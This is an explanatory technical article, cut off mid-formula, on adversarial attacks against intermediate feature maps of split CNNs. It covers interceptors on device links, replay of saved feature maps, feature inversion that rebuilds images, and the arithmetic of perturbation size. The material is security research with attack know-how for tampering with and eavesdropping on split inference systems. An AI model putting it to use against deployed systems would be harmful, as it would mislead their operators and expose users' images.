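# Adversarial attacks on the intermediate feature maps of a CNN without access to inputs or labels

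## What are feature maps, and how can an outsider reach them?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that classifies images through a series of calculations called layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers and uses multipliers called weights, set during training, to compute another array for the next layer. The arrays between the image and the final answer are the network's feature maps. Normally they exist briefly in one computer's memory and nobody looks at them, but some systems divide a network between two or more machines and must send feature maps from one machine to the next.

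Jenhani, Bensalem and colleagues (2025) built a small system of this kind in *Optimizing Split Learning Latency in TinyML-Based IoT Systems*. A camera feeds a cheap microcontroller board, which computes the first layers of MobileNetV2, a compact CNN for phones and similar devices. A second board ten centimetres away receives the resulting feature map by radio, computes the remaining layers and sends back the class probabilities. At the split point they measured in most detail, the feature map holds 7 × 7 × 112 = 5,488 numbers, which fit into four Wi-Fi packets.

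Jenhani and colleagues measured delay and did not attack the system, but a third party between the boards could do so by rewriting those packets. The second board would run its layers on whatever arrived, with no copy of the picture to check against. In this feature-map attack, the third party has never seen the picture and does not know the correct answer. The layers before the split point form the head of the network, and the layers after it form the tail.

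### From an image to a feature map

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. For example, a greyscale image might be six pixels wide and six high, with the three left columns black (0) and the three right columns white (1). A three-by-three filter with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives 0 over a flat area and 3 wherever it straddles the boundary between black and white. The filter fits in four positions across and four down, so the output is a 4 × 4 array in which every row is 0, 3, 3, 0. A second filter with the signs reversed gives rows of 0, −3, −3, 0.

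Next, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves the first array unchanged and turns the second into zeros. Pooling then shrinks the arrays. The common version, max pooling, keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, so each 4 × 4 array becomes 2 × 2. The result is a feature map of size 2 × 2 × 2 (height × width × number of filters). The slice from each filter is called a channel. The first channel holds four 3s and the second holds four 0s.

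A real network repeats these steps many times, with filters that span all the channels of the previous layer, and its last layer outputs one score per class. Suppose the toy network has two classes, "bright on the right" and "bright on the left", and takes the average of the first channel as the score for one and the average of the second channel as the score for the other. The scores are 3 and 0. The softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

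p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the score of class i and the sum runs over all classes j. For scores of 3 and 0 it gives about 0.95 and 0.05, and people usually read the larger number as the network's confidence. Now let somebody swap the two channels after the head has computed them. The scores become 0 and 3, and the tail outputs "bright on the left" with the same 95 percent confidence, although every pixel is as it was. Softmax confidence depends on the scores alone, so a high value is no evidence that the feature map is genuine.

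Research on misleading classifiers began with pixels, and with much subtler changes than this swap. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. A standard recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

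Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the correct class and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss responds to a small increase in each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero), and ε sets how far each pixel moves. The same arithmetic works on a feature map. In the toy network it lowers each 3 and raises each 0 by ε, and the answer flips once ε passes 1.5. But the formula requires the correct class and a gradient computed through the network, and an outsider on the link between two boards has neither.

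### Why engineers split networks

The simplest reason to split a network across devices is memory. The smallest processors have tens to hundreds of kilobytes of working memory, and compressing a network's weights does not always help, because the feature maps take up most of the space while the network runs. Lu, Suresh and colleagues (2026) report in *Split CNN Inference on Networked Microcontrollers* that MobileNetV2 needs several megabytes at its peak, while a typical microcontroller has 512 kilobytes. Even a single layer may not fit, so they divided individual layers, giving each microcontroller some of the output numbers to compute. The network then ran, but with three microcontrollers one image took 43 seconds, about 28 of them for communication. With eight, computing time fell from 15 seconds to 7, but communication time rose to almost 50.

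The older arguments for splitting a network between a device and the cloud are speed and battery life. In *Neurosurgeon*, Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017) proposed a system that divides a network between a phone and the cloud and moves the split point as conditions change. It cut latency (the wait for an answer) by a factor of up to 40.7 and the phone's energy use by up to 94.7 percent, according to *Where Should Models Run?* (2026), a paper on placing AI models in future mobile networks.

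Those are best cases, and newer measurements show less benefit from splitting. *To Offload or Not To Offload* (2025) tested MobileNetV2 across a small Nvidia computer and a server-class accelerator, over a 50-megabit connection. Running everything on the small computer beat all three split points. In *Real-World Modeling of Computation Offloading for Neural Networks with Early Exits* (2025), sending the whole job to the server was up to 2.5 times faster than processing it all locally, and local processing used 2.6 times as much energy. Whether splitting helps depends on the neural network, the connection and the two machines, and quite often the best choice seems to be running everything on one machine.

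Privacy is another reason to send a feature map, since the photograph stays on the device. But Chi, Owusu and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Partitioning*, noted that an attacker can often reconstruct a fairly accurate estimate of the input from the output of the local layers, and they proposed a special training method to make this harder. An attacker without access to the input may therefore still be able to learn a good deal about it.

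The split point determines the size of the feature map an interceptor finds. On the boards that Jenhani and colleagues tested, an early split produces a map of 56 × 56 × 48, about 150 kilobytes, which takes more than a hundred Wi-Fi packets to send. A late split produces a map of 7 × 7 × 56, which takes two. Nadar (2026), in *Not All Split Points Are Created Equal*, found that when a server runs the rest of the network, later feature maps compress much better, but splitting early or in the middle takes more computation off the device.

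Most of this research pairs a weak device with a strong server. The systems of Jenhani and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues instead use horizontal collaboration, in which edge devices share the work among themselves and no cloud or edge server computes any layers. (Lu and colleagues did use a PC, but only to pass numbers between the microcontrollers.) The difference matters for security because in horizontal collaboration a single image can cause many transfers, and every participant may be a cheap device that strangers can physically reach. With a server, there is typically one transfer, and one end of it is in a machine room.

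### Four places to alter a feature map

An attacker can reach feature maps through the network link, as in the opening example. *AdVAR-DNN* (Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy, 2025) describes this route most explicitly. It assumes that the device and the server can both be trusted, and places the attacker on the path between them, perhaps at a relay. This attacker sees each complete feature map as it passes, which in the paper's first experiments was an array of 14 × 14 × 512, or 100,352 numbers. The attacker can store those arrays for later study and replace any or all of the numbers in the next one, but can't see the image, the weights or the split point. Yousefi and colleagues argue that small devices often transmit without encryption because it uses energy and time. They declare how the attacker gets onto the path out of scope, so their work addresses what an attacker could do from that position,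 but not how hard it is to reach. Encryption with authentication, where the devices use it, is meant to stop an attacker on the path from reading or altering the feature maps.

It does not protect against a dishonest participant, because a device that takes part in the computation must be able to read the numbers. Such a device can read whatever the others send it and the weights of the layers it runs, and it can output anything. How much data it receives depends on the design. In a simple chain, a device in the middle receives one whole feature map and sends on another. In the system of Lu and colleagues, a worker receives only the numbers it needs for its share of the layer, while the coordinating PC handles all of them, about 4.2 megabytes per image with three workers. Taking over the PC would therefore be far more useful to an attacker than taking over a microcontroller. The first device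 in a chain has the image and could alter that instead, and the last one computes the answer and could report a false one.

A third route goes through the chip. Chip designers commonly buy circuit blocks from other firms, and a supplier could hide a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, in one of them. The Trojan can access the binary values that pass through its block, but nothing marks which layer or image they belong to. It can change these values before any encryption for the network. But it has to be small enough to escape notice, which leaves little room for the computation that a method like FGSM requires.

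The last place is memory outside the chip. Accelerators, the specialised processors that run neural networks, hold some data on the chip and keep the rest in separate memory. The first layer of VGG19, an older and larger CNN, outputs 224 × 224 × 64 numbers for a standard image, or 3.2 megabytes at one byte each. An accelerator with less room than that must write at least part of the map to external memory and read it back. Villarrubia, Costero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving inference time in multi-TPU systems with profiled model segmentation*, found that access to external memory quickly becomes a bottleneck on Google's small Edge TPU accelerator. They relieved it by splitting a network across up to four chips. This affects security because the chips then have to pass feature maps to one another.

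An attacker who can read and write the external memory, through malicious software or a probe on the wires, can see the parts of the feature maps stored there and overwrite them before the accelerator reads them back. The same memory may well also hold the weights and even the camera image. Assuming that the attacker knows only feature maps therefore means assuming that they can reach only certain addresses, and a real attacker might know more.

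### How common is split inference?

Split inference is much easier to find in papers and draft standards than in products. 3GPP, the mobile industry's standards body, has included it in its plans for 5G. In the 3GPP text, reproduced in itecspec's *6.40 AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, the device runs a model up to a particular layer and sends the intermediate data to a network endpoint, which runs the rest. MPEG, the group behind the common video formats, is preparing a standard for compressing feature maps in transit and issued a committee draft in the spring of 2026. ISO, the international standards organisation, lists the draft as under development, and it was not among the standards that MPEG completed at its following meeting, in July. (MPEG calls the device's part of the model the "backbone" and the server's part the "head", whereas Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based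 Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, follow much of the research in using "head" for the device's part.) Companies do not usually spend years standardising a format they never expect to use, so this work suggests that they intend to use split inference, but it doesn't show that they already do.

There is little evidence that split models are used in practice. The clearest case is Coral's *Pipeline a model with multiple Edge TPUs*, the documentation for a commercial product, which explains how to divide one model among several Edge TPU chips that pass intermediate results along. But those chips sit next to each other, with no wireless link for an outsider to tap. Intel's *Enterprise Framework for Local AI*, last updated in May 2026, advertises software from OpenInfer that partitions models across robots, drones and industrial devices,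 but doesn't show how many customers use it that way. *DSD* (2025), a paper on dividing language models between edge and cloud, states that commercial and open-source systems have adopted the technique, but supports this with two projects from 2020. *Where Should Models Run?* (November 2026) instead describes the usual choice as running a model entirely on the device, at the edge or in the cloud. That fits the measurements above, in which running the whole model at one end or the other often performed best.

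Yousefi and colleagues describe no real attack outside the laboratory, though they had good reason to cite one, and the field has no standard example. With so few known deployments, we would expect this whether or not the attack is practical. Researchers have also not looked very hard. According to Esposito and colleagues, most security work on distributed AI has dealt with collaborative training, and much less with split networks in operation. An incident would also be easy to miss, because an operator who reviewed a misclassified image would find an unaltered photograph with the wrong label, and CNNs make many such errors without an attack.

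## What does this attacker know, compared with one who alters pixels?

A feature-map attacker has more power over the numbers inside the network than a pixel attacker, but usually knows much less. To compare them exactly, call the image x, its correct class y and its feature map h = head(x), so that the network's answer is tail(h). A pixel attacker looks for a change δ to the image such that

tail(head(x + δ)) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

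where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change (often the largest change to any one pixel) and ε is a limit small enough that a person would not notice. A feature-map attacker looks for a change to the feature map such that

tail(h + δ) ≠ y

and this δ has one entry for each number in the feature map. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023) defines both attacks for an attacker on an insecure network between a mobile device and a server. It limits the size of δ in both cases, by analogy with pixels. But feature values have no natural range as pixels do, and the only firm bound on them is the largest number that the computer's format can hold.

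### Which feature maps can each attacker produce?

In the toy network described earlier, a picture that is white on the right produces a feature map with four 3s in the first channel and four 0s in the second. A pixel attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, a common limit in research, can lower the 3s to about 2.6 and raise the 0s to about 0.2, which does not change the network's answer. To flip it, the attacker needs a limit of more than half the brightness range. By then they can make the left side brighter than the right, so the new answer is correct. A feature-map attacker can flip the answer without changing the picture, by writing four 0s in the first channel and four 3s in the second.

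Small pixel changes fool real networks far more easily than this toy network, but in both, a pixel attacker can only produce feature maps that the head computes from some image close to the original. A feature-map attacker who knew the image and the head could copy any pixel attack by sending head(x + δ), and could also send arrays that no image produces. For example, no image produces a 10 in the toy network's first channel. The filter has three positive weights of 1 and no pixel exceeds 1, so its output never exceeds 3.

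In large networks, nearly all possible arrays may be of this kind. The photographs that Yousefi and colleagues used each hold 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, while the feature map holds 100,352 at half of the twelve split points they tested. A head with 3,072 inputs cannot fill a space of 100,352 dimensions, so the feature maps of real pictures occupy only a very small part of it.

The tail was not trained on arrays from outside that slice, so its output for them is hard to predict, and the receiver might notice the strange values. Replaying a feature map saved from an earlier image avoids both problems if the split point has not moved. If the system's images are spread evenly over 100 classes, a saved map picked at random belongs to a different class from the current image 99 times out of 100. Replay requires no knowledge of the image, the label or the weights, and a pixel attacker limited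 to a small ε has no equivalent attack.

### Pixel attacks that aim at feature maps

Many papers on "feature-space" attacks study attackers who edit pixels rather than the feature maps themselves. These attackers use feature maps to decide how to change an image, and the head then computes the feature map from the edited image.

For example, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, took a source image, such as a dog, and a target image from another class, such as a plane. They measured the distance between the two feature maps at a chosen layer L:

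J = ‖f_L(target) − f_L(source)‖₂

where f_L is the network up to that layer. In ten small steps they changed the dog's pixels to reduce J, keeping every pixel within its valid range. They did this on a network of their own and then showed the altered images to a different one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they let each pixel move by up to 0.07 of the brightness range. Images made with a network called DenseNet-121 then raised the error rate of a separate ResNet-50 to 91 percent, about the same as random guessing.

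This method works only if small pixel changes can move the dog's feature map close enough to the plane's. A feature-map attacker does not need this condition, because they could send the plane's feature map itself, which makes J zero in one step.

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, replaced the single target image with small classifiers, each trained to estimate the probability that a feature map belongs to a given class. The attack then edited the image to raise that probability, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best version made a ResNet-50 choose the attacker's class for about 31 percent of the images.

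*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that starts from an image that already fools one network. The attack edits the pixels again to enlarge the disturbance at one layer while roughly keeping its direction, so that the image fools other networks more often. Huang and colleagues observed that a disturbance can grow much larger in the feature map without becoming more visible in the image.

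All three methods require the image and a substitute network trained for a similar task. Someone who only intercepts feature maps has no image to edit, so success rates from these papers are not evidence about feature-map attacks.

### What each attacker has to work with

| | Pixel attacker | Feature-map attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Image and correct class | Has the image and usually knows the class | Has neither |
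| Network | Knows anything from all the weights to none; may own a substitute | Usually lacks the tail; may also lack the head and the split point |
| Reach | Feature maps that the head computes from a slightly altered image | Any array of the right size |
| Limit on size | A person should not notice, and pixels must stay in their valid range | The number format, and whatever the receiver checks |
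| Feedback | Often the network's predictions, sometimes gradients | None, unless the answer travels over a link the attacker can read |
| Stealth | The picture looks normal to people | The numbers look normal to a program, or the answer looks confident |

The right-hand column describes a typical case, but papers differ a good deal, even in what they mean by "black-box". Huang and colleagues' black-box attacker sees the network's predictions. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, use the term for someone who can run chosen images through the head and read the resulting feature maps, without knowing the head's weights or which layer produced the maps. The black-box attacker of Yousefi and colleagues can do neither and only observes other people's feature maps. *PrivDFS* (2025), a paper on protecting the inputs of split networks, uses "grey-box" for an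 attacker who knows the whole tail and can query the head, but does not know the head's weights.

Yousefi and colleagues make the strictest of these assumptions, but a real attacker in the system they describe might know more. They assume that the attacker does not know the split point. But the split point can change between images, so their device sends it to the server along with the feature map, and an attacker who can read the feature map could presumably read the split point too. The device also stores the entire trained network, so a stolen or purchased copy might reveal the weights.

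Feedback may also be easier to get than the table suggests. In the two-board system of Jenhani and colleagues, the second board sends the class probabilities back by radio. An attacker who can intercept the radio traffic in both directions learns the network's prediction for every image whose feature maps they don't alter. The prediction arrives too late to help attack that image, but over time the attacker could collect feature maps with mostly correct labels.

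*StAIn*, a study of attacks by dishonest devices in horizontal collaboration, assumes that the attacker has no access to the input. Yet its main tests alter the output of the first layer, and the device that computes that layer must have the image. The assumption therefore fits only a party placed after that device, such as someone on its outgoing link, or the next device in the chain if it alters what it receives before running its own layers. The accuracy measurements can still be useful, because the tail's response to a given set of altered numbers is the same whoever altered them.

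### What counts as stealth when nobody looks?

In a pixel attack, ε is a proxy for what a human viewer would notice. Nobody views a feature map, so keeping δ small has no obvious value in itself. If a channel is zero for every normal image, a program that checks for it can detect even a small nonzero value there. Replaying a saved feature map changes a large share of the values, but the result is still a normal map with normal statistics.

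A receiver could check the range of the values, the share of zeros or the average of each channel, or train a detector on examples of tampering. Yousefi and colleagues consider only the final answer. They assume that very low confidence may set off an alarm, so their attacker tries to cause confident mistakes. Confidence is a weak test of stealth, because an attack that passes it might still fail a simple check on the range of the values. Swapping the channels of the toy network, for example, left its confidence at exactly 95 percent. A claim that a feature-map attack is stealthy holds only for the checks included in the paper's experiments.

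### Can the attacker reconstruct the image?

Chi and colleagues warned that an attacker can often estimate the input from a feature map. Researchers call this feature inversion and mostly study it as a privacy threat, but the attacker could also use the reconstructed image to infer the missing label.

The method determines what the attacker needs. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who has only the model from one who also has images similar to the victim's. With the model alone, the attacker can search for the victim's picture by guessing an image, running it through the head, comparing the result with the intercepted feature map, and adjusting the guess until the two nearly match. An attacker who also has similar images can train a second network to turn feature maps back into pictures.

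Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, improved the search method by using an image generator trained on public photographs to restrict the guesses to realistic faces. They attacked a ResNet-18 that classified faces 64 pixels wide, and measured quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A PSNR of 30 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 3 percent of the brightness range, and 20 to about 10 percent. PSNR was 33.1 at the earliest of three split points, 27.4 at the middle and 21.8 at the last. It fell by one to three decibels when the public faces came from a different collection.

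Those results are for an attacker who knows all the weights and knows that the pictures are faces. When Qiu and colleagues let the attacker only query the head, quality dropped sharply.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, got much better results without the weights. They presented their method, FIA-Flow, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It learns from pairs of images and feature maps. One network translates a feature map into the code of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses pictures to short codes and rebuilds them. A second network, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion, corrects the code in a single step, and the VAE then turns it into a picture.

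They trained FIA-Flow on 4,096 pairs and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An ordinary classifier then tried to name the correct class from each rebuilt picture, and a vision-language model judged whether the original and the rebuilt picture showed the same main object. The victim network, a ResNet-50, has four stages of layers, and the results depended heavily on where they split it:

| Split point in ResNet-50 | PSNR | Classifier finds the correct class | Same main object |
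|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 30.0 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Stage 2 | 29.7 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Stage 3 | 26.3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Stage 4 | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

For comparison, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues measured about 76 percent accuracy for a ResNet-50 on unaltered ImageNet photographs, so a picture rebuilt from any of the first three stages is nearly as useful as the original to an attacker who wants the label.

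The sudden fall at stage 4 agrees with *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025), which reports that the uncertainty left about an image after someone has seen its feature map jumps abruptly in one part of the network. The paper disputes the common belief that each extra layer in the head makes inversion steadily harder.

Even at stage 4, 37 percent is far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. But rebuilding the picture is an indirect way to find the label at that depth. The victim's own tail still classifies most images correctly from the same feature maps, so they preserve the class much better than the picture. An attacker with labelled images and query access to the head would probably do better to train a classifier directly on feature maps. This is much harder without labels, since Yousefi and colleagues found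 that the feature maps they collected did not form clear groups by class.

The amount of training data mattered surprisingly little. At stage 4, Ren and colleagues cut the number of pairs from 4,096 to 128, and the classifier still correctly classified 27.7 percent of the rebuilt pictures. It did better with 256 pairs than with 1,024, so small differences between these figures probably mean nothing. So few pairs were probably enough because Stable Diffusion had already learned what photographs look like from a huge number of pictures.

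A generator of this kind also invents details. Perera and colleagues explain that many different images can produce the same feature map, so no method can recover the original exactly, and a sharp picture may be inaccurate. They trained their method on 68,410 pairs and tested it on five recent networks. With their method, an independent classifier gave the rebuilt picture the same class as the original for 79 to 81 percent of the images, compared with 76 to 79 percent for FIA-Flow in its default form.

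Perera and colleagues also tested feature maps that the device had altered before sending. They scored the rebuilt pictures by how well another program could outline the objects in them. The score fell from 65.9 to 60.2 when the device used DISCO, a defence that removes some of the channels, and to 37.7 when it compressed the feature maps heavily with JPEG. Heavy compression also reduced the victim network's accuracy less than DISCO did (0.8 points against 2.0). A system that compresses its feature maps only to save bandwidth may therefore gain some privacy as well.

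Inversion does not always work. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026) reports an attempt to rebuild CIFAR-10 pictures from intermediate features that produced nothing recognisable, and for networks trained from scratch the results looked like noise. The failure may be due to the attack as much as the networks. The result covers one method with one set of data, and a stronger method might succeed on the same feature maps.

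The main obstacle for an attacker on the link is getting pairs of images and feature maps. FIA-Flow learns from images that the attacker has run through the victim's head, whereas the attacker of Yousefi and colleagues has thousands of feature maps and no images to go with them. *PrivDFS* lists query rate limits among the measures that restrict how much an attacker can collect. Those measures suit an online service better than a camera in a public place. Someone who can listen to the camera's link could hold 128 printed photographs in front of it and record what it sends, or buy the same model of camera and do this at home. If the head comes from a public network, the attacker can compute as many pairs as they like, and *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on encrypted training, treats features and a public network together as enough to reconstruct an approximation of the input.

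An attacker who alters a feature map in transit has less time than an eavesdropper, who can store the map and work on it for hours. An attacker who wants to know the class before rewriting the map must finish before the receiver times out, which rules out the 20,000 search steps that Qiu and colleagues used. FIA-Flow needs only one pass through its networks, but Ren and colleagues ran it on data-centre processors, and it would be much slower on a small relay beside a camera. A hardware Trojan is far too small to run an image generator, so it probably won't be able to reconstruct the picture, however good inversion becomes.

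## When does a disturbance inside the network change its answer?

A disturbance changes the network's answer when it lifts another class's score above the score of the current winner. How large it has to be depends mostly on its direction. The easiest case to work out is a linear tail, in which each class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the feature map:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k holds one weight for each number in the feature map h, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and b_k is a constant. Suppose the network currently chooses class A, with a lead (the margin) of m = z_A − z_B over a rival class B. A disturbance δ adds w_k · δ to each score, so B overtakes A when

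w · δ > m, with w = w_B − w_A

In the toy network, w is −1/4 for each of the four numbers in the first channel and +1/4 for each of the four in the second, and the margin is 3. Lowering every 3 by ε and raising every 0 by ε gives w · δ = 2ε, so the answer flips once ε passes 1.5, as before. With more than two classes, each other class has its own condition of this kind, and the answer changes as soon as any of them holds.

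### Four disturbances of equal size

If no number in the feature map may change by more than ε, the strongest disturbance moves every number by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where the weight is negative. No term in w · δ is then negative, so the total is ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With two classes and a linear tail, FGSM produces this disturbance.

An attacker who does not know the weights could instead add or subtract ε at random, with equal probability, for each number. Most of the effects then cancel. On average w · δ is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Half the time the disturbance increases A's lead.

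Adding ε to every number is even simpler. It changes B's score relative to A's by ε times the plain sum of the weights. If the positive and negative weights balance, as in the toy network, this change is zero. Otherwise, the shift favours the same classes for every image, whereas coin tosses favour different classes each time.

The attacker could also move the feature map part of the way towards h′, a map saved from an image of class B. Call the fraction of the way t, and let m′ be B's lead over A in the saved map. In a linear tail, B's lead then rises steadily from −m to m′, and B overtakes A when

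t > m / (m + m′)

If the network is equally sure of both images, its answer changes halfway between their feature maps. A step from one map toward the other changes individual values by different amounts. When the step is scaled so that the largest change is ε, it moves the network toward the other answer by ε(m + m′) divided by the largest difference between corresponding values in the two maps, where m and m′ are the network's margins on the two images.

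| Disturbance | Push towards B | What the attacker needs | ε that flips the toy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the signs of w | ε‖w‖₁ | The sign of every weight | 1.5 |
| Random signs | Typically ε‖w‖₂, in either direction | Nothing | Typically about 4.2 |
| Constant shift | ε × sum of w | Nothing | None |
| Step towards a saved map | ε(m + m′) / largest difference | One saved map of another class | 1.5 |

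In the toy network, the step works as well as the aligned disturbance only because the network's two possible feature maps are mirror images. In a real network, the step would be weaker than the aligned disturbance for the same ε.

The gap between aligned and random disturbances grows with the size of the feature map. If the d weights are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, then ‖w‖₁ is close to d·s·√(2/π) and ‖w‖₂ is close to s·√d, so

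‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ ≈ √(2d/π)

Yousefi and colleagues attacked a 14 × 14 × 512 map, so d = 100,352. At that size, an attacker who knows the signs of the weights needs changes only about 1/253 as large as one who guesses. The factor is about 59 for the 5,488 numbers that passed between the boards of Jenhani and colleagues, and about 44 for a CIFAR image of 3,072 numbers.

In this model, if the attacker gets a share q of the signs right, and is no more likely to be right about large weights than small ones, the push is (2q − 1)ε‖w‖₁. Even with only 51 percent of the signs right, the push on the large map is five times the typical push of random signs.

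But the factor of 250 assumes Gaussian weights. If all the weights had the same absolute value, it would be √d, or about 317. If only 1 percent of the numbers mattered, all equally, it would be about 32, and if the tail used a single number, it would be 1.

### The theory of random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a matching result for pixels. They measured a disturbance by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an input with d dimensions, a disturbance in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long as the shortest one that changes the label. If an attacker can search for the best disturbance within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m). An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1 percent of the dimensions therefore needs a disturbance only about ten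 times the minimum length.

For a linear classifier, the result requires only that the direction or subspace be random. For other classifiers, the boundary between the current class and each nearby class must also be smooth and nearly flat around the image, and it must be flatter as m/d shrinks. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, for subspaces with as few as 1 percent of the dimensions.

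*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to limits on each entry, like the one ε sets here. It derived the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants, and its value of √(2d/π) for random weights. Using 200 ImageNet photographs, the researchers searched for the noise level at which 1.5 percent of random draws changed VGG-19's label. Their fitted formula matched the results well. For a standard image of 150,528 numbers, it gives a noise level about 160 times the smallest aligned disturbance.

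The same mathematics applies whether a whole network receives an image or its tail receives a feature map. However, the assumptions may hold less well inside the network, and these tests were all on pixels.

Random noise can still be harmful despite the factor of 250, because a feature-map attacker can send larger noise, up to whatever limit the receiver checks.

### What ReLU, pooling and normalisation change

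A tail made of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling is piecewise linear. As long as a disturbance leaves every ReLU input on the same side of zero and the same number largest in every pooling block, the formulas above hold exactly, and w is the gradient of B's lead. A larger disturbance switches some ReLUs on or off, which changes w. Attacks stronger than FGSM therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

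A ReLU at the start of the tail erases any disturbance to numbers that are well below zero. If one number in a 2 × 2 block leads the others by more than 2ε, max pooling passes on only the changes to that number. If this held for every block of the 100,352-number map, only 25,088 numbers would matter and the factor would fall from 253 to about 126. When all four numbers are zero, which is common after a ReLU, random changes of ±ε leave at least one number at +ε in 15 cases out of 16. The pooled value then rises by 0.875ε on average, so max pooling turns zero-mean noise largely into a constant shift.

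Batch normalisation, the usual kind in CNNs, rescales each channel using an average and a spread stored during training. At inference this is a fixed linear step, and it amplifies disturbances in channels whose values normally vary little. Other kinds of normalisation compute the average from the current feature map and subtract it, which removes a constant shift if normalisation is the first step in the tail.

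The layers after the split can also weaken noise. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, scaled to 10 percent of that input's length. The relative error fell rapidly as the noise passed through later layers. Their explanation is that a trained layer strongly amplifies a few directions, and real feature maps lie mostly along those, while Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions. If that is right, a step towards another image's feature map should not fade in the same way, because it lies along the same directions as real feature maps.

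### Why ε needs a scale

An ε of 16/255 means the same in every network that takes ordinary images, but feature values have no fixed range. If an engineer multiplies the head's output by ten and divides the weights of the tail's first layer by ten, the network gives the same answer for every image, but a feature-map attacker needs an ε ten times as large for the same effect. An ε of 0.5 in feature units therefore means very little unless the paper also reports how large the feature values normally are.

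There are two good ways round this. Arora and colleagues gave the noise as a percentage of the feature map's own length. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, used pixel attacks as the ruler. They attacked the test images through their pixels, recorded the largest change in the feature map for each image, and set ε at that layer in proportion to the average:

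ε_i ∝ mean of ‖h_i(x) − h_i(x_adv)‖∞

where h_i(x) is the feature map at layer i, x_adv is the attacked image and ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single number.

Kumari and colleagues applied this to networks trained on attacked images to resist pixel attacks. One such network correctly classified 87 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images and about 47 percent when an attack changed their pixels by up to 8/255. Its accuracy fell further when the attack instead changed an intermediate feature map within the matching ε. Training a network to resist pixel attacks may therefore leave the layers after that feature map vulnerable. But the formula determines ε only up to a constant, and the size of the accuracy gap depends on that constant.

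### Noise inside VGG19

Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, measured how much noise a tail tolerates, as background for a detector of altered feature maps. They trained VGG19 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and took the feature map at layer 20 for all 10,000 test images. They then added impulsive noise, in which most disturbances are small and a few are very large. The noise follows a symmetric alpha-stable distribution with a scale κ and an index a. It is Gaussian when a is 2, and its spikes become more extreme as a falls towards 0.

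| Level | a | κ | Chance of hitting each number | Share of images with noise | Accuracy change (points) | Change per noisy image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 15% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Moderate | 1.6 | 0.02 | 1% | 30% | −0.16 | −0.5 |
| Severe | 1.4 | 0.08 | 10% | 30% | −0.57 | −1.9 |
| Extreme | 1.2 | 0.12 | 15% | 50% | −8.29 | −16.6 |

The last column is the accuracy change divided by the share of images that had any noise. At the severe level, about 7,000 of the 10,000 images were untouched, and the network lost 57 correct answers among the other 3,000. At the extreme level, it lost 829 among about 5,000, or one in six. The overall drops of 0.57 and 8.29 points therefore understate the tail's sensitivity to noise. Even so, the severe level's drop of 1.9 points among noisy images is small, given that the noise changed about 10,000 numbers in each feature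 map.

Why is extreme noise so much worse than severe noise? By the formula for the distribution, half of all hits move a number by less than about 0.17 at either level. The difference is in the spikes. The largest in a typical feature map is around 70 at the severe level and around 320 at the extreme level. Spikes like these do not average out as coin tosses do. If all the weights have the same size, the typical push from n hits is

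(κn)^(1/a)

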